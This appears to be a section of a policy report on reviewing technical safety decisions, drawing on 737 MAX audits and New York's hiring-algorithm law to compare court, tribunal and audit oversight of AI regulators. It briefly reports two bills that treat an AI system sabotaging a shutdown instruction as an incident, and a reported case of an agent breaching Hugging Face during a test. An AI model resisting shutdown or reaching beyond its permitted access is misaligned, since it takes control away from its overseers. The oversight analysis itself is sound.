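On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing another 157. In both cases, MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings. The FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States three days after the second crash.

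### The international review of 2019

In June 2019 the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its chair, Christopher Hart, had led the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. None of the members from the FAA had worked on certifying the MAX. The group met for four weeks in total, questioned FAA and Boeing staff, and spent two weeks studying Boeing's certification documents and data.

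The group found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the rule did not require them to examine how changes might affect each other or the aircraft as a whole. Boeing had not updated some certification documents after it changed MCAS, and it had described the system in fragments. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently judge whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

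The group thought delegation, which most aviation authorities use, could be safe if the regulator stayed involved. But it thought the FAA's office may have had too few specialists on the project. Some of Boeing's certification staff also seemed to have worked under undue pressure.

The members made 12 main recommendations. They wanted the FAA to assess every design change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew, and to make sure it heard about changes during certification. They also wanted it to hire enough experienced engineers and to let Boeing's certification staff speak to it without fear of punishment.

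The Joint Authorities Technical Review was better qualified to study Boeing's technical documents than most auditors or judges. But the FAA decided what the group would examine and told it that its work would not inform the decision on when the MAX could fly again. The FAA had also asked whether the design was suitable for maintenance, but the group lacked the maintenance expertise to reach a view. A government that asked outside scientists to review its AI testers might get equally good technical advice, but it could also steer them away from the most important decision.

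### The inspector general's reports

The FAA and the Office of Inspector General (OIG) both belong to the Transportation Department, but the OIG does not answer to the FAA. Nine days after the Ethiopian crash, the transportation secretary asked the OIG for a factual history of the 737 MAX's certification, and several members of Congress made similar requests. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) published a timeline without recommendations.

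The timeline still showed that Boeing officials decided at an internal meeting in June 2013 to present MCAS as a modification to an existing system. The inspector general had obtained the minutes. The Columbian reports that they did this so that the FAA would not require more pilot training. Boeing's earliest briefings gave the FAA few details of MCAS.

In a February 2021 assessment, the Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had "followed the established certification process", but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an old design. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify the changes that mattered, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one of them. FAA engineers did not fully understand the system until after the first crash.

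The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. They included clearer guidance on pilots' reaction times and a procedure for manufacturers to report changes to their safety assessments. The inspector general also asked the FAA to consider whether Boeing engineers had a conflict of interest when they both finalised a design and assessed it on the FAA's behalf.

An AI regulator could easily repeat the FAA's mistake. If developers decide which updates are important enough to report, a regulator may approve one version of a model and never examine a change that makes it more dangerous. An auditor could check for unexamined changes by comparing the version the regulator tested with the version on sale, without judging whether either was safe.

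### What happened to the recommendations

Congress acted fastest, passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after the international review and the inspector general's timeline but before his final report. The statute makes manufacturers of large passenger aircraft disclose certain safety information to the FAA itself, even when the FAA has delegated the certification work. The requirement covers any system that can affect the flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS could.

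The FAA has been slower to write the detailed rules. It issued interim instructions in November 2023, and in January 2024 it proposed that a manufacturer should report important changes within three business days of discovering them. In March 2026 it issued another notice to its staff, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*.

Reform of the Changed Product Rule has taken longer still. It was the first recommendation of both the international review in 2019 and the inspector general in 2021. The FAA wanted to coordinate any change with foreign regulators, which have similar rules. In April 2024 it set up an advisory committee, which submitted its report that December, and the FAA then asked for more information. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), dated July 8, has 28 further recommendations, many about how to define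 terms such as "significant change". The FAA still has to decide which to adopt.

In June 2026 the inspector general listed 12 of the 14 recommendations as closed, but one of the two still open, on reforming the Changed Product Rule, dealt with a central weakness that both reviews had found. The other was about how an FAA group that assesses pilots' needs records its approvals and flight tests.

The FAA has changed how it handles some approvals. According to the FAA (2026), it performed or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls and safety assessments itself when it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026. But it still delegates work to Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's authority for three years. It has also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft from July 20, 2026, a power it had taken away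 for the MAX in 2019.

### Why a court would probably have missed the problem

A person with a substantial interest in an FAA order can ask a federal appeals court to review it, but normally has to file within 60 days. The Lion Air crash happened more than 19 months after the FAA approved the 737 MAX. Before the crash, hardly anyone outside Boeing and the FAA knew enough about MCAS to complain about it, because the flight manual did not mention the system.

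A timely challenge would also have been hard to win because the FAA had followed its process. Under *State Farm*, a court could have asked whether the FAA had ignored an important aspect of the problem. But the court would have looked for the answer in the administrative record, and Boeing had never given the FAA its 2016 assessment. On that record, the approval might have seemed reasonable. The inspector general could see what was missing by comparing the FAA's files with Boeing's.

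Outsiders who want to check the regulator's technical work have much less access. In 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the passengers' group FlyersRights filed a Freedom of Information Act request for documents about Boeing's proposed fixes so that independent experts could study them. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FAA could withhold them as Boeing's confidential commercial information.

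The Senate Commerce Committee reported in December 2020 that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. Its staff also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of the work to return the MAX to service, and the original certification had relied on a wrong assumption about reaction time. An auditor who reads only the final test results could easily miss such interference.

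The auditors' main disadvantage was that their detailed reviews came after 346 people had died. Auditors can start earlier, because they do not need a victim or a lawsuit to begin a review. In 2015, while Boeing was still certifying the MAX, the same inspector general's office published a survey in which many Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure from managers. Although the survey was not specifically about the MAX, it gave the FAA a reason to be careful about delegation. The agency nevertheless delegated the rest of the certification plans to Boeing over the next two years.

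### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions, if the employer relies on it heavily enough. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

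The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the share of that group the software selects divided by the highest share it selects from any group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the duties to test and disclose, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

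In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits state and local bodies, published a critical audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. Auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

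The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, their data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but had not used it, nor had it consulted the city's technology office, though it could have.

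The gap between 1 and 17 is good evidence that the department's reviews were superficial, because both sets of officials reviewed the same documents. It is much weaker evidence of how many companies break the law, because the auditors counted potential violations rather than companies, and one company could account for several. The auditors also did not rerun the hiring software, so their recheck cannot show how biased the software was.

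The 32 companies were also an unusual group, because the department had taken them from lists of employers that had published bias audits. The most serious violation may be failing to carry out an audit, which nobody could detect by rereading published audits. Gerchick (2025) searched for every bias audit published under the law up to early November 2024 and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the others may not use software the law covers, so the lack of a published audit does not prove a violation, but a regulator would have good reason to ask them about it.

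### What the city refused to do

The comptroller made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 in full and one in part. The department promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, advice from the city's technology office, and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, advises employers on this law and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement, but their account largely agrees with DLA Piper's.

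The department refused to research why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources limited it mainly to responding to complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it might look at some of them.

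Relying on complaints is often a sensible way for a public body to decide how to spend a limited budget, but it works only if complaints arrive. When three out of four test calls are misdirected, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law. The auditors could show this without questioning the city's policy, because they tested whether the department's chosen method worked. Even the NAO's rule against questioning policy objectives would probably allow that.

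The refusal to investigate also leaves the 17 potential violations unresolved. A judge in a court case about one of these companies would have had to decide whether it broke the law, but the comptroller could only publish the suspicion and leave any investigation to the department. An individual lawsuit, however, probably would not have revealed that most callers never reached the department.

The comptroller can follow up on an audit to see what has changed. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that a follow-up to a separate 2023 audit of how New York City's own agencies use AI had found that the city had only partly carried out the earlier recommendations. The city still relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. Its technology office said it was reviewing the findings and pointed out that its latest annual list documented a record number of tools. A longer list may reflect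 better reporting or more use of AI, and an auditor would have to examine some agencies directly to find out which.

### Auditing a government's AI testers

An auditor could ask similar questions of the public bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the NAO can audit it. The US Commerce Department's inspector general can examine both the bureau that issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic and the centre that tested the company's safeguards.

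The mistakes over the 737 MAX suggest that auditors could check whether the test results reached the officials who made the decision, and whether the developer had changed the model or its filters since the tests. They also suggest asking who chose the assumptions that most affected the result, such as how much skill or patience an attacker would have. Auditors could then repeat a sample of the tests, as the New York auditors repeated the city's reviews. This would be harder with an AI model, because an inspector general can subpoena a developer's documents but would probably need the developer's cooperation to run new tests on the model.

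Secrecy is less of an obstacle to an auditor than to a developer. The US threshold for a "covered frontier model" is classified, but an inspector general with the right security clearance could read it and check whether officials applied it consistently. The public might see only a heavily redacted report and would have to trust the auditor about the rest.

Timing would be a bigger problem. The inspector general's final report on the MAX came almost two years after the transportation secretary asked for a review, whereas the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Even a much faster audit would have come too late to help the company or its customers. But it could have changed how the department handled the next order, especially if auditors examined a sample of its decisions every year instead of waiting for a scandal.

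A legislature could also give auditors more influence without letting them overturn decisions. It could require the regulator to reopen any case in which an auditor found a probable mistake, and to publish its reasons if it reached the same decision. Under that rule, New York City's department would have had to investigate the 17 potential violations, but it would still have decided whether each company had broken the law.

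## Which standard suits a technical safety decision

Auditors leave the final decision to the regulator. Giving that decision to someone else makes sense only if that person can improve on the regulator's judgement quickly enough to matter. The reviewers in the cases so far had very different powers.

| Decision | Reviewer | Standard | Evidence allowed | Possible remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
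| Assuming that stored nuclear waste would not leak (*Baltimore Gas*) | US Supreme Court | Arbitrary-and-capricious, at its most deferential | Administrative record | Cancel the rule | Regulator won |
| Cancelling the seat belt and airbag rule (*State Farm*) | US Supreme Court | Arbitrary-and-capricious | Administrative record | Send the decision back | Regulator lost |
| The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Federal district court | Probably ultra vires and constitutional claims only | Court never reached the evidence | Block the order | Legion dropped its case |
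| Excluding Claude under section 3252 | Federal district court | Arbitrary-and-capricious, plus constitutional claims | Administrative record and background statements; more for constitutional claims | Cancel the exclusion | Pentagon lost |
| Excluding Claude under FASCSA | D.C. Circuit | Similar, but more deferential in practice | Mainly the record | Cancel the exclusion | Pentagon won; Anthropic wants a rehearing |
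| Waymo's robotaxi permit | California Court of Appeal | Strong presumption that the regulator was right | Regulator's record | Cancel the permit | Regulator won |
| Advice on traffic near Ashdown Forest | English High Court | Irrationality | Mainly written evidence | Cancel part of a housing plan | Regulator lost |
| Bunnings' facial recognition | Administrative Review Tribunal | Merits | New documents, witnesses and experts | Replace the decision | Regulator lost its main finding and kept three |
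| The waste plant in Enfield | Australian courts | Jurisdictional fact | New evidence, including experts | Declare the approval invalid | High Court told judges to classify the plant themselves |
| Clearview's British fine | First-tier Tribunal | Merits | New evidence | Replace the decision | No ruling yet on the alleged breaches |
| Tests of triclosan | ECHA's board of appeal | Any error in the disputed science | Some new evidence | Cancel, replace or send back | Regulator won on most requests |
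| OpenAI's Italian fine | Civil court in Rome | Legality, starting with jurisdiction | Court never reached the alleged violations | Cancel or reduce the fine | Regulator lost |
| Certifying the 737 MAX | Inspector general | Performance audit | FAA and Boeing files, interviews | Recommendations | FAA accepted all 14 |
| Enforcing New York's hiring-algorithm law | State comptroller | Performance audit | Department's files, test calls | Recommendations | Department accepted 10 of 13 in full |

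Regulators have lost under deferential standards and won most of a case before an expert board, so the standard alone doesn't determine who wins. Because these disputes are famous or recent, they are also a poor guide to how often each kind of review succeeds. The kinds of review are easier to compare when every reviewer considers the same decision.

### An invented approval

In a hypothetical case, a statute lets a regulator approve an AI model only if attacks on its safeguards succeed less than 5% of the time. The regulator's testers try 200 attacks and six succeed, a rate of 3%, so the regulator approves the model.

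The 200 attacks are only a sample of what people might try, so the true rate could be higher than 3%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 5.8%, meaning that if the true rate were 5.8%, a test of this size would produce six or fewer successes only about 5% of the time. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% would do at least this well in about 12% of such tests. A larger test would reduce the uncertainty. With 12 successes in 400 attacks, the observed rate is still 3%, but the upper bound falls to about 4.8%. All these figures assume that the attacks are independent and typical of real ones, so testers who tried 200 variations of one trick would learn much less.

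The statute doesn't specify how sure the regulator must be that the model's true rate is below 5%. If every rate is treated as equally likely at the outset, the probability is now about 88%. The model therefore easily meets the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a fact be more likely than not, but it fails if the statute requires 95% confidence.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer could do |
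|---|---|
| Merits tribunal | Order more attacks, decide how much certainty the statute requires, and keep or replace the approval |
| Expert board like ECHA's | Overturn the approval if leaving out the upper bound was an error, even a subtle one |
| Australian court, if the rate is a jurisdictional fact | Hear evidence and find the rate itself, probably on the civil standard |
| American court under the APA | Decide what "less than 5%" means, then send the approval back if the regulator ignored the uncertainty, or uphold it if the regulator gave good reasons for accepting it |
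| EU court | Ask whether 200 attacks could support the conclusion, probably with a similar result |
| English court | Uphold the approval as rational, unless the regulator had broken its own published rule on uncertainty |
| California court reviewing the CPUC | Uphold the approval, because a reasonable person could rely on the 3% |
| American court hearing an ultra vires claim | Dismiss the claim as an ordinary argument about what a statute means |
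| Performance auditor | Recalculate the bound, check whether other approvals rest on samples this small, and recommend larger tests |

If the regulator had refused the model because of the 5.8%, most of these courts would probably have upheld that decision too. A court that checks only legality can uphold either decision, while a merits tribunal has to choose one. The legislature could avoid much of the dispute by requiring the upper bound to be below 5%. A model tested with 200 attacks would then pass only if no more than four succeeded.

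### A fresh decision by an expert tribunal

Only a reviewer who can decide afresh is sure to determine whether the model is safe enough, the question that matters most to the public. Telecoms companies made a similar argument when defending merits appeals against Ofcom, and the General Court saw no reason for ECHA's expert board to look only for obvious mistakes.

Environmental campaigners have argued that judicial review is too shallow for scientific disputes. Caine and Broadbent describe complaints against Britain under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation and access to justice in environmental matters. The complainants objected that judges do not examine the substance of decisions. The treaty's compliance committee considered a 2008 complaint and found no breach, but noted that the irrationality test set a "very high threshold for review". Another complaint followed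 in 2017.

Caine and Broadbent think a judge who works only from documents is unlikely to uncover uncertainty that officials left out of their reasons. In the invented case, a tribunal could ask the testers how they chose the 200 attacks, and that choice may matter more than the calculation.

The first difficulty is that a tribunal's members may know less about attacking AI models than the witnesses do. Specialist judges are of limited help if the standard of review stays the same. Judges in England's Planning Court, for example, specialise in planning law but apply the same test as judges in the general court.

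The other objection is that a tribunal that chose a stricter threshold would be deciding how much danger the public should accept, even though voters could not remove its members. Caine and Broadbent point out that environmental decisions involve political, moral and cultural values as well as science. They quote Lord Sumption, a former judge of Britain's Supreme Court, who thinks the public overrates judges and undervalues politics as a way to settle disagreements. This is a good reason to keep a tribunal from choosing the threshold, but it applies only weakly to checking whether a model met one.

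### Close review of reasoning and evidence

Judge Leventhal, the EU judges in *Tetra Laval* and Judge Lin in Anthropic's California case all thought courts should read the evidence and ask whether it supports the regulator's conclusion. A judge can do this without knowing the right answer. In the invented case, the judge only needs to notice that nobody accounted for the uncertainty in a sample of 200. The regulator still makes the final decision and answers to the legislature for it.

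English judges have occasionally questioned officials for this limited purpose. In a case about two wind turbines in Denbighshire, Wales, a council employee had decided that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment. The Court of Appeal held that only cross-examining her could show whether her written statement gave her reasons at the time or justified the decision afterwards. A court could question an official who certified or restricted an AI system in the same way, without choosing between scientific theories.

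Judges can also check how a decision-maker treated expert advice. In a case about Isle of Wight ferries, the court held that Wightlink, the ferry company that had to assess the effect on protected sites, needed "cogent and compelling reasons" to depart from Natural England's advice. An AI regulator that approved a model against its own testers' advice might have to give equally strong reasons.

Judge Bazelon's warning is the main reply. Judges who disagree about policy may also disagree about which studies matter, as happened when the court split over leaded petrol. Lord Diplock, a British judge, thought cross-examination tempted courts to replace the decision-maker's view of the facts with their own. Close review can also produce longer reasons without better decisions. The regulator could add a paragraph about the 5.8% and approve the model again. That paragraph would still be useful, because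 auditors and outside scientists could check it.

### Strong deference

The Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas* and *Seven County*, the English Court of Appeal and the D.C. Circuit majority in Anthropic's case all preferred to leave technical or security predictions largely to the government. The legislature gave the job to a body with staff, data and experience, and an elected government can answer for its mistakes. Courts also cannot check a prediction about an attack that has not happened, and a judge who wrongly puts a dangerous model back on sale exposes the public to harm.

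Deference is also quick and predictable. In the hypothetical case, a regulator that had considered the 5.8% could approve the model without worrying that a judge would prefer another statistical method.

Courts defer to a regulator's expertise on the assumption that the regulator used it. The Commerce Department gave no technical reasons in its June letter to Anthropic, and a judge who deferred to the department would not have known whether its testers agreed with the order. Political accountability also works poorly when the public doesn't know what the government decided or why. Deference is easier to justify when a regulator publishes its methods, applies them consistently and records its staff's disagreements.

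### Audit without power to overturn

Auditing, as practiced by New York's comptroller and the US inspectors general, is a more modest approach. An auditor can look for patterns of mistakes across many decisions, and an auditor's mistake cannot by itself put a dangerous model back on the market.

Even if an auditor correctly finds that a decision was wrong, a good model may stay off the market or a bad one may stay on it. Audit also gives no direct remedy to a company that the government has punished unfairly, so it works better alongside court review than in place of it.

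### Speed, secrecy and changing models

A full rehearing as slow as the Bunnings review would have come too late to help Anthropic, because the June order lasted only 18 days. A court working from documents can act faster. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's restrictions in March, the same month Hegseth formally excluded Claude.

In December 2026, Congress tried to speed up review of environmental permits by sending the president a bill that limits it. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) reports that the bill sets 150-day limits on court challenges and restricts who may sue and what they may win. It also lets permit applicants sue if they believe discriminatory government policies are delaying them. A similar rule for AI would give developers certainty, but outsiders might discover a model's dangers only after the deadline, as they did with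 the 737 MAX.

Secrecy does the most damage to a merits hearing, which depends on each side's experts challenging the other's evidence. If the developer may not see how the government broke its safeguards, its experts cannot point out any mistakes the testers made. A judge or an auditor can at least read the secret file privately. Secrecy does the least damage to very deferential review, because the court would examine the least evidence anyway.

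Models also change during a case. If a merits tribunal considers each new version, the developer might keep changing the model until it passes, so the tribunal would need to commit to one version and one date for its tests. It may be simpler to require the regulator to decide quickly whether a new version still needs the restriction, and to let the court review that decision.

### When deeper review reduces mistakes

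A reviewer can correct wrong decisions but can also overturn right ones. Suppose a regulator decides wrongly in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer reverses a share *c* of the wrong decisions and a share *d* of the right ones. Review removes *c·e* of the errors and adds *d·(1 − e)* new ones, so the total falls only if:

*c·e > d·(1 − e)*

If a regulator makes 1,000 decisions with *e* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.60, it gets 100 wrong, and the reviewer corrects 60 of them. If *d* = 0.05, the reviewer also overturns 45 of the 900 right decisions. That leaves 85 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. If *d* = 0.08, the reviewer overturns 72 right decisions, and the error rate rises to 11.2%. Review breaks even when *d* is about 0.067.

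A reviewer has to be more accurate when the regulator makes few mistakes. If the regulator erred in only 2% of cases, the same reviewer would make things worse if it overturned more than about 1.2% of the regulator's right decisions. Deeper review probably raises both *c* and *d*, because it gives the reviewer more power to overturn right decisions as well as wrong ones. Expert members, good evidence and time to think should raise *c* more than *d*.

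The formula leaves out some important effects. People usually challenge only some decisions, and if they choose the weakest ones, the error rate among challenged decisions will be higher than the regulator's average. It may not be higher if companies sue whenever enough money is at stake. The prospect of review may also make the regulator more careful, which lowers *e* before any case begins. A court that sends a decision back corrects an error only if the regulator then reaches a better result.

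Nobody has published these rates for an AI regulator. An auditor could estimate *e* by retesting a random sample of approved and restricted models. The legislature could then use the estimate to judge whether deeper review was likely to be worthwhile.

### Unequal costs and interim orders

The formula counts every error equally, but a wrongful approval may let someone cause deaths, while a wrongful restriction deprives people of a useful model. If only developers can sue, the reviewer sees only restrictions. With the same illustrative figures and *d* = 0.05, review of 100 restrictions would lift six wrongful ones and, on average, 4.5 justified ones. Total errors would fall, but total harm would rise if putting a dangerous model back on sale did more than about 1.33 times as much harm as restricting a safe one.

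When outsiders challenge approvals, the unequal harms of wrongly approving and wrongly blocking a model have the opposite effect. A reviewer who sometimes blocks a safe model may still do more good than harm by catching a few dangerous ones. This is an argument for reviewing approvals at least as closely as restrictions, although outsiders often find it harder to get a case heard. Wrongful restrictions do further harm if a government uses them to punish its critics, because other companies may then keep quiet about safety or accept unreasonable demands.

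An interim order, which applies while a case is running, can make mistakes less harmful. A court reviewing a decision to switch off a model could restore access only for existing customers with known identities, or restore the model but require the developer to keep a disputed feature disabled. A court reviewing an approval could delay the release or limit the number of users.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if the approval proves mistaken, but once a developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. The case for delaying an approval is therefore strongest just before the weights become public. The judge has to decide whether to delay it when the evidence is thinnest, so an interim order should be short-term and easy to revise.

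### Two bills on emergency orders

In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give the government explicit powers to shut down advanced AI models. The sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) include three members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

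| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Ground | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable on a new finding | No limit |
| Review inside the department | Developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing; decision within 30 days of the request | Company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration; no answer within five days counts as refusal |
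| Access to a court | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order |
| Standard in court | Arbitrary-and-capricious | Not stated |
| Suspension during review | Only if the court orders it | A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order; no rule for the court case |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is broadly a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, and every order would have to include criteria for lifting it. Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic included neither. The arbitrary-and-capricious standard would also give judges the power of review that Congress withheld from them over export controls.

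The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, which makes the hearing less independent. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, but the bill requires only "adequate evidence", which it does not define. The Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order. If the department had published testing methods, it would have to apply them before making its finding, but it could avoid this duty by not publishing any, since the emergency provisions do not require it to.

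The biggest gap is in the first 45 days, because a court generally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, most legal objections to it would never reach a judge. An order as short as the June one could end before any court examined it. The bill preserves claims that the emergency provisions or the Secretary's authority violate the Constitution, but that exception may not cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech.

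The bill would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used export controls for that purpose instead. Officials might reply that they were worried about a smaller risk, and a judge would then have to work out their real reason. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the department could raise but not lower. A dangerous model trained more efficiently might fall outside the law.

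An emergency order would also cover later versions of the model unless the Secretary excluded them. This would stop a developer from avoiding the order with a minor update, but it would keep a safer version off the market. The developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court sooner. Its covered incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A court can check whether an incident happened more easily than it can check a prediction. The response must also be "proportionate", so a company could argue that a slowdown would have been enough.

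However, the definition of an incident would cause disputes. It includes a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could mean a serious loss of control or an ordinary malfunction. It also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal test. A court might have to decide whether a breach that begins in a test but reaches another company counts as an incident.

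The Homeland Security Secretary would have to report to Congress on the decision but would not have to give the company written reasons. The D.C. Circuit would probably apply the usual APA standard because the bill doesn't set a different one, but the court might have little reasoning to review. Neither bill's emergency procedure would let outsiders challenge a decision to leave a model on sale.

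In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Trahan's office had published a summary of changes to how the FRONTIER Act treats state laws, but no new bill text had been released. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for safety rules for frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

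### Safeguards and objections from outside Congress

Two think tanks with very different politics have criticised the government's current approach for similar reasons. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration finished its voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. The group accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June order may have been legitimate. But it worries that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or favour a company in which the president's family had invested.

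The group wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override a restriction. Disclosure would help both courts and auditors. The override would be harder to use because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must normally pass a law, which the president can veto, to reverse an official's decision. The group does not specify how closely judges should examine the technical evidence.

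The libertarian Cato Institute opposes licensing AI models the way the FDA licenses drugs, because it expects powerful companies to capture the process and politicians to abuse it. But it considers the current informal system "somehow worse" than formal licensing. A licensing agency at least has to make decisions on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals. After the June order, companies still didn't know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

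This objection applies to every standard of review. An expert tribunal could invent a threshold if the regulator had none, but it would then be making policy. Neither a court nor an auditor could set one. Published criteria would therefore help whichever reviewer Congress chose.

### Who has to prove what

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers whether requiring approval for AI models would violate the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects text that people create with AI, but probably not a model's weights. If a court treated approval rules as a restriction on speech, earlier cases about permits and censorship would require clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A court might not require these safeguards if it found that the rules did not target the content of a model's output.

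In the invented case, a reviewer who examined the evidence equally closely could reach opposite results depending on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time, six successes in 200 attacks are too many. If the government must show that the rate is 5% or more, it cannot justify a refusal, because the best estimate is 3%.

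Mark and Scher also expect developers to demonstrate safety through extensive testing, so the law would have to divide the work between the developer and the regulator. It could require the developer to run at least 400 attacks by a published method, and the regulator to justify refusing any model that met the standard. This would prevent a developer from benefiting from a test too small to reveal much, and a regulator from inventing a new objection afterwards.

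Placing the burden of proof on the government is easier to defend for restrictions on a model already on sale, because people depend on the model and there is evidence of how it behaves in use. A new model has no such history, and its developer usually knows far more about it than the regulator does. In an emergency, Congress could let the government act on weaker evidence for a few days and require stronger proof to continue. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring a full written finding for a final order, but 45 days is a long time to wait for that finding.
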